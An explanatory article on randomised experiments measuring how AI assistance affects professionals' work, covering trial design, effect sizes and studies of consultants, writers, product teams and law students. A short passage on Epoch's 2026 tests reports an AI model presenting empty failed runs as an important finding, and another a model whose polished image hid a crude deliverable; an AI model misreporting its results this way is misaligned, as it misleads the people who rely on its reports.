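# What experiments show about AI assistance and the quality of expert work

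## How do these experiments work, and what do they measure?

Experiments on AI assistance give some people an AI system to work with, withhold it from others who do the same work, and compare the results. Researchers have run such experiments with management consultants, lawyers, programmers, doctors and other professionals since 2023, soon after the chatbot ChatGPT brought large language models to a wide public. These models are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to write and answer in ordinary language. By October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a statistical summary of the field that AI agents update automatically, had gathered 420 peer-reviewed papers that measured people's performance with and without generative AI. Some of the participants were not professionals but crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online.

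AI safety researchers often call these experiments human uplift studies, which *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines as studies of how access to AI affects human performance. The older, more general term is randomised controlled trial.

### What the AI does

"AI assistance" covers tools that have little in common. A detection aid only marks images, for example by drawing a box around a possible polyp during a colonoscopy or shading a suspicious patch on a mammogram. The doctor still sees the whole image. A chatbot answers whatever the user types. A doctor can describe a case, ask for likely diagnoses, and then challenge the answer or ask for more, so the help depends partly on the questions. An agent carries out a whole task. It opens files, runs programs, tries again when something goes wrong, and hands back finished work. The human gives instructions at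 the start and checks the product at the end.

Good results with detection aids are weak evidence about coding agents, because the user has to judge different things. A radiologist decides about each mark the aid makes, while a programmer may have to judge a thousand lines of code that she did not write.

### Why chance decides who gets the AI

Suppose a law firm buys a chatbot, lets anyone use it, and finds a year later that the users write better briefs than the non-users. The chatbot may have helped, or the keenest lawyers, who already wrote better briefs, may have been the first to use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of proposed standards for the field, lists several ways AI use and good performance can go together without one causing the other: the users differ from the start, they are more motivated, or the organisation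 changed something else at the same time.

Random assignment deals with this by taking the choice away from the lawyers. If a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, keen and reluctant lawyers land in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and so do skilled and weak ones. The same goes for traits that nobody thought to measure. The lawyers without the chatbot form the control group: the participants who do the same work without the AI under test. Some differences between the groups remain by luck, but, as J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations* explains, they tend to shrink as the groups grow, and statistical methods can estimate how large a difference luck alone might produce. (J-PAL is a network of researchers who run randomised tests of social programmes.)

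Random assignment determines only who is given access to the AI. Some lawyers given the chatbot will ignore it, and some in the control group may use another one on their phones. Researchers usually still compare the original groups, because people who choose to use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't. This comparison measures the effect of having access to the AI, which can be smaller than the effect of using it.

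### The main designs

The simplest design compares separate groups. For example, a hundred tax advisers answer the same ten client questions, and fifty of them, chosen at random, use a chatbot. Because each adviser works either with or without the chatbot, experience in one condition can't affect performance in the other. But advisers differ a great deal in skill, so researchers need many of them to detect a modest effect of the AI.

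A crossover design tests each person both with and without AI. For example, thirty radiologists might each read one set of scans with a detection aid and another without it, with the order of the two conditions chosen at random. Each radiologist serves as their own control, so the experiment needs fewer people. *Including variants on randomized trials* (Higgins, Eldridge and Li, 2024), a chapter of the standard handbook for reviewers of medical evidence, describes two dangers. The first is a period effect, in which people get quicker with practice or become tired. Having half the group start with the AI and half without it cancels this out. The second is carry-over, in which the first condition still affects behaviour in the second, usually making the difference look smaller than it is. Drug trials can avoid this by waiting until the drug has left the body, but a radiologist who has learned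 from the aid where to look will not forget it during a short break.

Researchers can also randomise tasks instead of people. For example, a programmer lists forty repairs she plans to make to her software, and a coin flip determines whether she may use AI for each one. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used this design with experienced open-source developers. The design tests real work and compares each developer with herself, but it also gives her a reason to leave out tasks she would hate to do without AI. Randomising developers would remove that reason, though METR expects that fewer would take part and that a real effect would be harder to detect.

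Sometimes chance has to allocate whole clinicians or whole clinics. Take twenty clinics with fifty patients each. Ten clinics install a chatbot for their doctors and ten do not. Randomising individual patients would work badly here, since a doctor who has picked up an idea from the chatbot in the morning will apply it to everyone in the afternoon. The price is precision. Patients of one clinic resemble one another, so a thousand patients in twenty clinics carry less information than a thousand independent ones. Higgins and colleagues give the correction: divide the number of patients by

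1 + (M − 1) × ICC,

where M is the average number of patients per clinic and ICC, the intracluster correlation, expresses how alike the patients of one clinic are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). With M = 50 and an ICC of only 0.05, the divisor is 3.45, and the thousand patients count as about 290. An analysis that skips this step overstates its own certainty and may report an effect that is not there. The same trap exists wherever a few doctors each judge many cases. In a variant, the stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts without the AI and the clinics switch to it one after another in random order. Managers like this because everyone gets the tool in the end, but the analysis then has to separate the AI from anything else that changed over those months.

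A before-and-after comparison involves no randomisation. For example, a hospital might count its diagnostic errors in the year before it bought an AI system and in the year after. If errors fell, the AI may be the reason, but the hospital may also have hired better staff or seen easier patients. J-PAL regards such studies as valuable where a randomised one is not feasible, provided that their assumptions hold. Here, the assumption is that nothing else important changed.

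### Human alone, human with AI, AI alone

Most of these experiments compare a human working alone with a human who has AI. Fuller experiments also measure how well the AI does the same task alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, in which a human with AI does better than the human alone, from synergy, in which a human with AI does better than either the human or the AI alone.

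One series of experiments shows the difference between augmentation and synergy. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with AI. This large gain is augmentation, but the AI alone scored 73%, so the humans, on average, made its answers worse. When people had to identify birds in photographs, they scored 81% alone and the AI scored 73% alone, but together they reached 90%, which is synergy. Both experiments would look like successes for teamwork if the researchers had not also tested the AI alone.

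Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 summary by Vaccaro and colleagues tested AI alone. There can be good reasons to omit this test. Where law, ethics or safety requires a human to decide, the practical question is whether AI helps that person. Humans may also be worth keeping because they catch rare but very damaging mistakes, even if their average score is lower. Vaccaro and colleagues also suspect that many researchers and journals simply assume the human alone is the right comparison. An experiment that doesn't test AI alone can establish augmentation, but not whether the human added anything to what the AI would have done unaided.

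### What counts as better work

The cleanest way to measure quality is to check work against a known answer. In medicine, this usually means using a vignette, a written case that stands in for a real patient and has a known or agreed answer. Lawyers can work on an invented client in the same way. Much professional work, such as a memo or a business plan, has no single right answer, so researchers ask experts to grade it on a scale. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that graders not know who had AI, that they see the work in random order, and that researchers check how far the graders agree. Even then, graders can reward smooth or lengthy prose, which a chatbot produces with no effort from the user.

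Time is mostly easy to record when people use a chatbot, but harder when they use agents. Some of METR's developers worked on an unrelated job while they waited for the agent, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Speed also means little on its own. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a small randomised study in which five researchers tried to reproduce the computations of 20 scientific papers, with or without an AI agent. The agent shortened the work, but there was no answer key, so the study could not establish whether the faster reproductions were right.

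Errors differ in kind as well as number, and a single quality score can easily hide them. A missed cancer has very different consequences from a false alarm, and a clinical note can leave something out or include something untrue. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of clinicians working with language models and found that the quality of documentation improved while factual error rates stayed at roughly 26–36%.

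People ultimately care about results such as whether a patient recovers, a contract holds up in court, or software keeps running. These results take months or years to appear and depend on much besides the AI, so researchers often measure a surrogate outcome, which stands in for the result of interest. For example, they might use the quality of a doctor's notes as a surrogate for the patient's health. A surrogate is only as good as its correlation with the result it stands in for, and the strength of that correlation is often unknown.

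These measures can also give opposite results. Imagine a hundred business analysts who each write a report recommending one of three suppliers. Only one supplier is the right choice, and the data contain a trap. Fifty of the analysts, chosen at random, get a chatbot. The figures below are invented.

| | Control group | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 60 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Graders' average rating of the report, out of 10 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
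| Analysts who chose the right supplier | 40 of 50 (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

The results in the table are consistent with each other because the chatbot quickly wrote a clear, well-ordered case for the wrong supplier, some analysts adopted it, and the graders scored clarity and order. A firm that tracked only time and ratings would conclude that the AI was a success. In a 2023 experiment, management consultants using the language model GPT-4 produced a similar pattern on one task.

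### Reading the numbers

The share of right choices in the table falls from 80% to 60%. This is a fall of 20 percentage points, the difference between the two percentages. It is also a relative fall of 25%, because 20 is a quarter of 80. The share of wrong choices doubles, from 20% to 40%. All three descriptions are correct, so someone writing a press release can choose whichever sounds best.

With only fifty analysts in each group, luck could account for part of the gap. A confidence interval shows how much by giving the range of true effects compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. Here the range is a fall of about 2 to 38 points, so the AI probably did harm, but how much is very uncertain. With two hundred analysts in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to a fall of between 11 and 29 points. With twenty in each, it would stretch from a fall of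 48 points to a gain of 8, which is too wide to tell whether the AI helped or harmed.

Real intervals are often as wide. In METR's study of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. Among developers newly recruited later that year, tasks took 4% less time, but the interval ran from 15% less to 9% more, so the data fit a useful gain, a modest loss or no effect. The review by Wang and colleagues could combine only two studies of diagnostic and interpretive accuracy. Clinicians with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the interval was extreme, from 0.08 to 32.74 times, which makes the estimate almost uninformative. Even a narrow interval doesn't guarantee a sound result, because the calculation accounts for chance but not for a flawed design.

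Experiments measure results in different units, such as minutes, marks out of ten or the share of correct diagnoses, which makes them hard to compare. The effect size g puts the results on a common scale. It is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. The analyst groups' average ratings differ by 1.5 marks. If the standard deviation is 2 marks, the result is 0.75, and a small correction for sample size makes it g = 0.74. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average analyst with AI then scores higher than about 77% of the control group. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Across all the experiments in their 2026 summary, Vaccaro and colleagues estimated augmentation at g = 0.53, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.61.

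Vaccaro and colleagues warn against treating gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality as equivalent, even when they are on a common scale. An improvement of half a standard deviation in drafting speed may save a firm some money, while an improvement of the same size in tumour detection could save lives, so readers also need to see the results in their original units.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template sentence that any well-founded result should be able to fill. For the invented analysts, it would read, "Among business analysts choosing a supplier, access to this chatbot lowered the share of right choices by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 38), compared with analysts who had no AI, in a single session." The sentence should also include the model and its date. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people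 who had run such trials, and the difficulties these people reported included how quickly models change.

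## Why did the same AI help consultants on one task and mislead them on another?

In 2023, researchers ran an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them planned the launch of a new shoe, and those given access to the language model GPT-4 wrote better plans than those without it. The other half had to work out which of a company's brands had the most room to grow, and those with GPT-4 chose the wrong brand more than twice as often as those without it.

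Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues released the results as a working paper in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published the revised version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in March 2026. The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between tasks an AI does well and tasks it does badly. It is jagged because it does not match how hard the tasks seem to people. An AI can do well on one task and badly on another that a consultant finds equally demanding, and she has no obvious way to tell which is which.

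### The consultants, the AI and the stakes

The participants were about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level, and were early in their careers. Each first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The control group continued without AI. The second group had access to GPT-4, in the version available at the end of April 2023, through a company platform that worked like ChatGPT and logged every prompt and reply. The third group had the same tool plus videos and documents on how to prompt it effectively.

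The consultants had reasons to try hard. Everyone who made an honest effort earned a credit towards their annual bonus, except the bottom 5% of performers, who lost it. BCG also reported the top 20% to their supervisors. Of the consultants with access to GPT-4, 97.6% used it at least once, so the effect of having access should be close to the effect of using it.

The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to one set of tasks, 385 to the shoe tasks and 373 to the brand case. BCG professionals had designed both sets to resemble the firm's real work and to be similarly complex, and the team tested them on GPT-4 and revised them several times before the experiment. They kept the shoe tasks once they had confirmed that simple prompts produced useful, high-quality answers. For the brand case, they wanted a problem that nobody could solve by pasting the instructions into the chat window.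 The researchers therefore knew which side of the frontier each set was on, but not how the consultants would perform there.

### Inside the frontier: planning a new shoe

The shoe assignment had 18 parts and ran from the first idea to the market launch. Consultants proposed at least ten ideas for a shoe aimed at a neglected market or sport, divided the footwear market into segments, drafted a press release, and wrote a memo to persuade employees that the product would beat its competitors. An executive at a leading shoe company confirmed that the parts covered nearly all of the process their firm follows.

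Three graders, drawn from a pool of business students, scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. The control group averaged 4.38, compared with 5.68 for the consultants with GPT-4 and 5.86 for those who also had the overview. The two AI groups completed 12.2% more tasks and reached the last one 25.1% sooner, after a little over an hour instead of 84 minutes. Both the stronger and the weaker consultants improved, but the weaker ones improved more.

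The gain in quality averages 32% across the two AI groups. The working paper reported about 40%, a figure that still circulates. *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), an online summary from April 2026, repeats it a month after the journal version came out.

The shoe results show that consultants did better work with GPT-4 than without it. None of the three conditions tested GPT-4 alone, so the results don't show how much the consultants added. This matters more here than in most experiments because the researchers chose these tasks for how well GPT-4 handled them with little guidance.

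### Outside the frontier: choosing a brand

The brand assignment was based on the business cases BCG uses in job interviews. Consultants received a spreadsheet of a fictional company's financial data and a file of interviews with company insiders. They had to tell the chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth and suggest ways to improve it.

The task was difficult because details in the interviews changed what the figures in the spreadsheet meant. The spreadsheet looked complete, so a reader could easily pick the wrong brand from the figures alone. A consultant who read the interviews carefully and then went back to the spreadsheet would reach the right answer. GPT-4 had both documents, but according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the study, it handled the numbers correctly and missed the crucial point in the interviews.

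Suppose a spreadsheet shows that brand A's sales have grown by 12% a year and brand B's by 5%, which makes A look like the obvious choice. In the interviews, one sales manager mentions that A grew by opening shops in new cities and that no suitable cities are left. Another says that B has just signed its first foreign distributor. The spreadsheet is accurate, but it doesn't show that A's growth is about to stop and B's is about to pick up. To see this, a consultant has to connect the managers' remarks to the sales figures, which is harder than the arithmetic.

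The control group mostly noticed. The consultants with GPT-4 did so less often, and those with the prompting overview least of all:

| | Control group | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the recommendation, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

The fall in right answers is unlikely to be due to chance. If GPT-4 had made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the first two columns would appear in about two of every thousand experiments, and the gap for the overview group would be rarer still. The size of the fall is less certain. The paper's standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 4 to 24 percentage points for GPT-4 alone and 14 to 35 points for GPT-4 with the overview. Access to GPT-4 alone lowered accuracy by about as much as inexperience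 did, since consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were right about 12 points less often than their longer-serving colleagues.

The evidence that the training in prompting made things worse is weaker, because a difference of 11 points between the two AI groups could arise by chance about 8 times in a hundred. The trained group finished faster than the other AI group by a margin that would rarely arise by chance. Perhaps the training made people trust GPT-4 more and check its output less, but the experiment did not test this.

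Business students and BCG consultants who had not taken part rated each recommendation's coherence, judging how clear and persuasive it was without knowing which brand was correct. GPT-4 raised the ratings whether or not the answer was right. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored around 7, while right ones from the control group averaged just under 6. Only 20 people in the control group chose the wrong brand, so the comparison among wrong answers is based on a small sample. Still, a manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would have preferred many of the wrong ones.

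### Nineteen per cent or nineteen points?

According to the published paper's abstract, consultants with AI were "19% less likely" to produce a correct solution. The two AI groups combined were right 65% of the time, against 84.5% for the control group, a difference of about 19 percentage points, or 23% in relative terms.

The same abstract says that AI users completed 12.2% more of the shoe tasks, and this figure, unlike the 19%, is relative. The control group completed 82% of the tasks and the AI groups about 92%. The gain was therefore 10 points, or 12% in relative terms, while the loss on the brand case was 19 points, or 23%. The loss was nearly twice the gain on either measure, but a reader who compares the abstract's "19%" with its "12.2%" would think it was only about half again as large.

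### Why did the consultants follow a wrong answer?

The consultants who were given GPT-4 did not have to follow its advice. They had the same spreadsheet and interviews as the control group and could have done the task without it. About two thirds of them still reached the right answer, whether by correcting GPT-4, guiding it or ignoring it.

Harvard Business School attributes the failures to over-reliance, meaning that consultants trusted GPT-4's analysis and followed it to the wrong conclusion. The time they spent on the brand case fits this explanation. Participants could move on as soon as they finished, and a senior BCG manager told the researchers that the firm does not judge people on the hours they spend as long as they deliver on schedule. The AI users therefore gained little by hurrying, yet they spent between 18% and 30% less time on a problem that required careful reading. Still,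 the published analysis compares groups and does not trace individual consultants from the reply they received to the brand they chose. Over-reliance is the likeliest explanation, but the experiment did not measure it directly. Psychologists have long studied the same tendency with older machines and call it automation bias.

GPT-4's strengths probably made the error harder to catch. It wrote well about both shoes and brands, but the quality of its writing didn't indicate whether its advice was right. A consultant who had seen it produce ten good product ideas in a minute had some reason to expect a good strategy too. That inference is often sound with a human colleague, because someone who writes a clear strategy memo has usually read the interviews.

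### How much can one hand-picked task prove?

The researchers chose the brand case because GPT-4 failed at it, so the result shows that AI can make skilled people's work worse, but not how often it does. If one consulting task in a hundred resembles the brand case, a firm that gives its consultants GPT-4 probably benefits a lot, but if one in three does, the firm may be paying for bad advice. The experiment doesn't show how common such tasks are. The researchers kept the shoe tasks because GPT-4 did them well, so the 32% gain in quality is not an estimate of what AI does for consulting work in general.

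Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single task outside the frontier is a limitation, but they defend the design as realistic. The case resembled those that BCG uses to choose its staff, and eleven of the firm's managing directors and partners confirmed that the skills it tests matter for recruitment, performance and promotion. They also argue that real projects will usually contain tasks on both sides of the frontier, and that consultants won't be told which are which. A single bad recommendation can also undo the benefit of many well-written documents. These are good reasons to believe that tasks like the brand case will come up in practice, but they don't show how often. Measuring that would require testing a random sample of a firm's tasks.

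Many consultants who used AI did not notice its errors on a problem that five out of six of their colleagues solved unaided. This shows more than that AI doesn't help with tasks it does badly, because a bad tool does harm only when people fail to notice its errors. Before the experiment, one could reasonably have expected well-paid graduates of top universities, with a bonus at stake, to notice them.

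The two halves also used different measures of quality. The researchers relied only on graders' opinions for the shoe tasks, which had no correct answers, but could also check whether consultants got the brand case right. Judged by graders' opinions alone, GPT-4 helped in both halves. A shoe plan could rest on a mistaken idea of the market without losing marks, unless a grader noticed. The difference between the two results may therefore come partly from how the researchers measured quality.

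The paper's justification is that BCG itself judges the two kinds of work in these two ways. The team also had specialists in shoe design regrade all 18 tasks, again without telling them who had used AI. The specialists found gains of 36% and 39% for the two AI groups, larger than those the business students had found. When they rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gains shrank to 12% and 14%. The regrading makes it unlikely that the gains appeared only because the students knew too little about shoes. It does less to rule out that fluent text impresses everyone, since BCG's own consultants were among the graders who gave high marks to wrong recommendations on the brand case.

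The researchers publicly registered their design and main measures before the experiment, but the registration did not include the idea of a jagged frontier or a detailed description of the tasks. The participants were junior staff at a firm that values quality within a deadline over speed, so more senior consultants, or workers paid by the piece, might behave differently.

### Where does the frontier lie in late 2026?

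The April 2023 version of GPT-4 is now several generations old, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues expected new models to keep moving tasks inside the frontier. The best recent evidence comes from tests that give whole jobs to an AI with no human involved. These tests show what AI can do alone, but not how it affects the work of a professional who uses it, since a half-right draft may save her an hour or mislead her.

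The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Its score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's work for the same brief. The index has 240 projects from 23 fields, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.3%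 for Fable 5.2, so the best model still falls short of the professional on most projects.

The index also provides a direct check on whether the frontier is jagged. If the same work were hard for AI and for people, AI's success rate would fall as projects took professionals longer. In the July results, it stayed flat or rose slightly. Models finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled professional does quickly. Attractive output could still hide a failure. Asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator. Anyone who opened the file for the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show could see that the model was crude and had no surface textures.

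Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each of six models had one attempt, without human help, and roughly the information a new employee would get. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean the work is 65% of the way to being automated, because the models may have met the easier requirements and because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every product if an employee had submitted it.

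One of the October failures resembles the brand case, in that the AI had the data but missed the circumstance that changed their meaning. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these empty runs as an important finding about what the models could do. The models were stronger on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and the group now partly automates that step.

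*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two newest. None met the standard for employees on any task, although two of Anthropic's models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. The two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so an employer relying on benchmarks would not have expected that gap. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans.

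Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the BCG experiment, sees a similar change in AI's weak spots. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the unevenness is harder to describe now that it is no longer a matter of simple errors. He asked Fable 5.2 to turn the poet W. H. Auden's famously punishing 1941 literature course into an enjoyable website. He found no major factual errors, but the first version was a dull series of web pages with tests, the second was a children's game about ringing bells, and the explanations of the poems' rhythm and wording left out what Auden himself had said about them. The model did not detect any of these problems itself, but it fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out. This was one user's trial, not a measurement.

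## How much does AI improve writing, product and legal work, and for whom?

Noy and Zhang began one of the earliest experiments with ChatGPT in January 2023, two months after its release, and reported it in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They used a survey website to recruit 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each did two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks from their own occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Experienced people in the same occupation graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI, and higher grades earned the writer a larger bonus.

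Everyone did the first task unaided. Before the second, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and were told they could use it. The control group signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had to make a similar effort. On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, or about 40%, and their grades were 18% higher, or 0.45 standard deviations. A fifth of the people offered ChatGPT did not use it, and between 10% and 20% of the control group did, so the effect of using it was probably larger than these figures.

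Most people handed in more or less what ChatGPT wrote. A third said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Those who edited spent 3.3 minutes on it on average, often just to fill in a placeholder or move a sentence, and people who edited longer did not get higher grades. Noy and Zhang also had graders mark ChatGPT's raw answers. The professionals who used ChatGPT scored no higher than those raw answers, so this is augmentation without synergy.

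The tasks suited ChatGPT because they called for clear, persuasive and fairly general prose, and a short prompt could describe them completely. Nobody checked the facts, because checking open-ended research would have exceeded the grading budget. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT in their jobs said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or their company's products. The 40% time saving is therefore a fair estimate for a generic press release in early 2023, but probably too high for a report whose author has to verify every figure.

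### New products at Procter & Gamble

Employees of a consumer goods company know a great deal about their customers and products, and they often work in teams. Between May and July 2024, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, the first author of the BCG experiment, and another group of researchers tested AI assistance under these conditions at Procter & Gamble. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) covers the work of 791 professionals, 776 of whom completed every survey. Each spent a day in an online workshop on a real problem from their own part of the business (baby care, feminine care, grooming or oral care). The company's leaders would see the best proposals.

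The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July workshops). Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, as early product teams at the company usually do. People with AI received an hour of training. Evaluators with backgrounds in business and technology then scored 550 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had produced them or how.

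The table compares each group with people who worked alone without AI. The intervals follow from the standard errors in the paper.

| | Quality gain, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Gain in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | 0.01 to 0.48 | 6.3% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.58 | 9.6% |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 | 10.2% |

The researchers emphasise that one person with AI did at least about as well as two people without it. The evidence that AI helps someone working alone is good, but the evidence that it helps pairs is weak. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, and a gap that large would appear in about one experiment in four even if AI made no difference to pairs.

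Pairs with AI were also the most likely to write a proposal that ranked in the top tenth, which matters to a company that will develop only a handful of the 550 ideas. About 15% did, compared with 6% of people working alone without AI. But the pairs had both a colleague and AI, so that gap can't be attributed to AI alone. The difference between pairs with and without AI could again easily be luck.

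AI seems to have improved the ideas themselves, not only the write-up. Earlier in the workshop, each person or pair had to list exactly five ideas before choosing one to develop, and those first ideas already scored higher with AI. They were rated higher for novelty and likely impact, with no significant difference in feasibility. The final proposals are weaker evidence because their lengths differed so much. People working alone wrote about 380 words without AI and nearly 900 with it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found no link between length and score among people without AI, so the evaluators did not simply reward length, but they may have reacted differently to AI-written proposals more than twice as long. AI-assisted proposals also resembled one another more closely than the others did, which could matter to a company that wants many different ideas to choose from.

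AI changed the kind of idea people proposed. Evaluators rated each proposal from 1 for purely commercial to 7 for highly technical. Without AI, researchers tended to propose more technical ideas, such as a new material, while marketers proposed more commercial ones, such as a new way to sell. With AI, the two professions' proposals were about equally technical, and this balance did not lower their quality.

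Something similar happened in the pairs. Without AI, their proposals tended to be either technical or commercial, as if one partner had prevailed. With AI, more of them fell in between. The change was modest. The pairs' score on the study's measure of clustering fell from 0.564 to 0.482, and a score above about 0.555 conventionally suggests two separate clusters. The result for people working alone is clearer, and probably more useful to a company that has trouble getting its chemists and marketers to meet.

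### Legal work with two kinds of AI

Legal work is a harder test because a well-written brief can still cite a case that does not exist. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which tested two newer tools with 127 students from two American law schools in October and November 2024. One tool was o1-preview, an OpenAI "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves relevant cases and statutes and then writes its answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Each student did two tasks without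 AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, in randomly assigned pairings of task and tool (University of Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). Practising lawyers helped design the tasks, which included an email to a client, a legal memo, a persuasive letter, the analysis of a complaint and a non-disclosure agreement.

The news site LawNext reported these results from the working paper:

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
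|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, in four of the six tasks | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved, in five of the six tasks | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Hallucinations, all tasks together | 11 | 3 |

The published version reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. Productivity gains usually look larger than time savings, because someone who needs a third less time per letter can write 50% more letters in a day.

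Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professional tone. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three of the tasks, whereas the earlier GPT-4 trial found almost no such gain. Accuracy improved reliably only when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document they had been given. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only task that involved a business deal rather than a dispute. One such task is not enough to tell whether AI is generally weaker at contracts.

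A hallucination is something an AI makes up, such as a court case, a quotation or a fact. Hallucinations were rare with both tools. Students used each tool for about 254 pieces of work (127 students with two tasks each), with 11 hallucinations for o1-preview, or about one for every 23 pieces, and 3 for Vincent AI, or about one for every 85. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that Vincent AI did not add hallucinations to the students' work. The difference between the tools is less certain than these counts suggest, because if both hallucinated equally often, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. Still, a lower rate with Vincent AI would be expected, because retrieval gives the model real sources to write from and gives the user something to check.

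The choice between the tools therefore depends on how much harm an error would do. An invented precedent counts as one flaw among others in a quality score, but a judge may penalise the lawyer who files it. For an internal memo that a colleague will check, o1-preview's deeper analysis may outweigh its extra hallucinations. The trial does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because Vincent AI also supplied ready-made prompts. Both tools are two years old, and newer legal products combine retrieval with reasoning models.

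The participants were upper-level students. Experienced practising lawyers might save less time, or spot an invented case sooner. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial. OpenAI and Vincent AI's owner gave the students free access but no money.

### Two small trials on the job

Clinical research coordinators run medical trials at hospitals, and must find details such as visit schedules and eligibility rules in protocols that can exceed a hundred pages. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) had 13 coordinators extract such details in a simulation. The coordinators worked at least 40% faster with an AI tool. The saving is plausible because the task is mostly searching, but the sample was small and all three researchers work for the company that makes the tool.

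AI can also affect whether people do a piece of work at all. On a machine learning course at Princeton, teaching assistants had to grade each answer but could choose whether to write a comment. Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, randomised whether an answer came with an AI-drafted comment or a blank space. The 11 teaching assistants commented more often when they had a draft, by 10.8 percentage points, and the students found the comments as useful as before. The teaching assistants spent about ten seconds more per answer, because they read, checked and edited comments they would otherwise have skipped. Measuring only speed would have missed the increase in feedback.

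### Weaker workers often gain most

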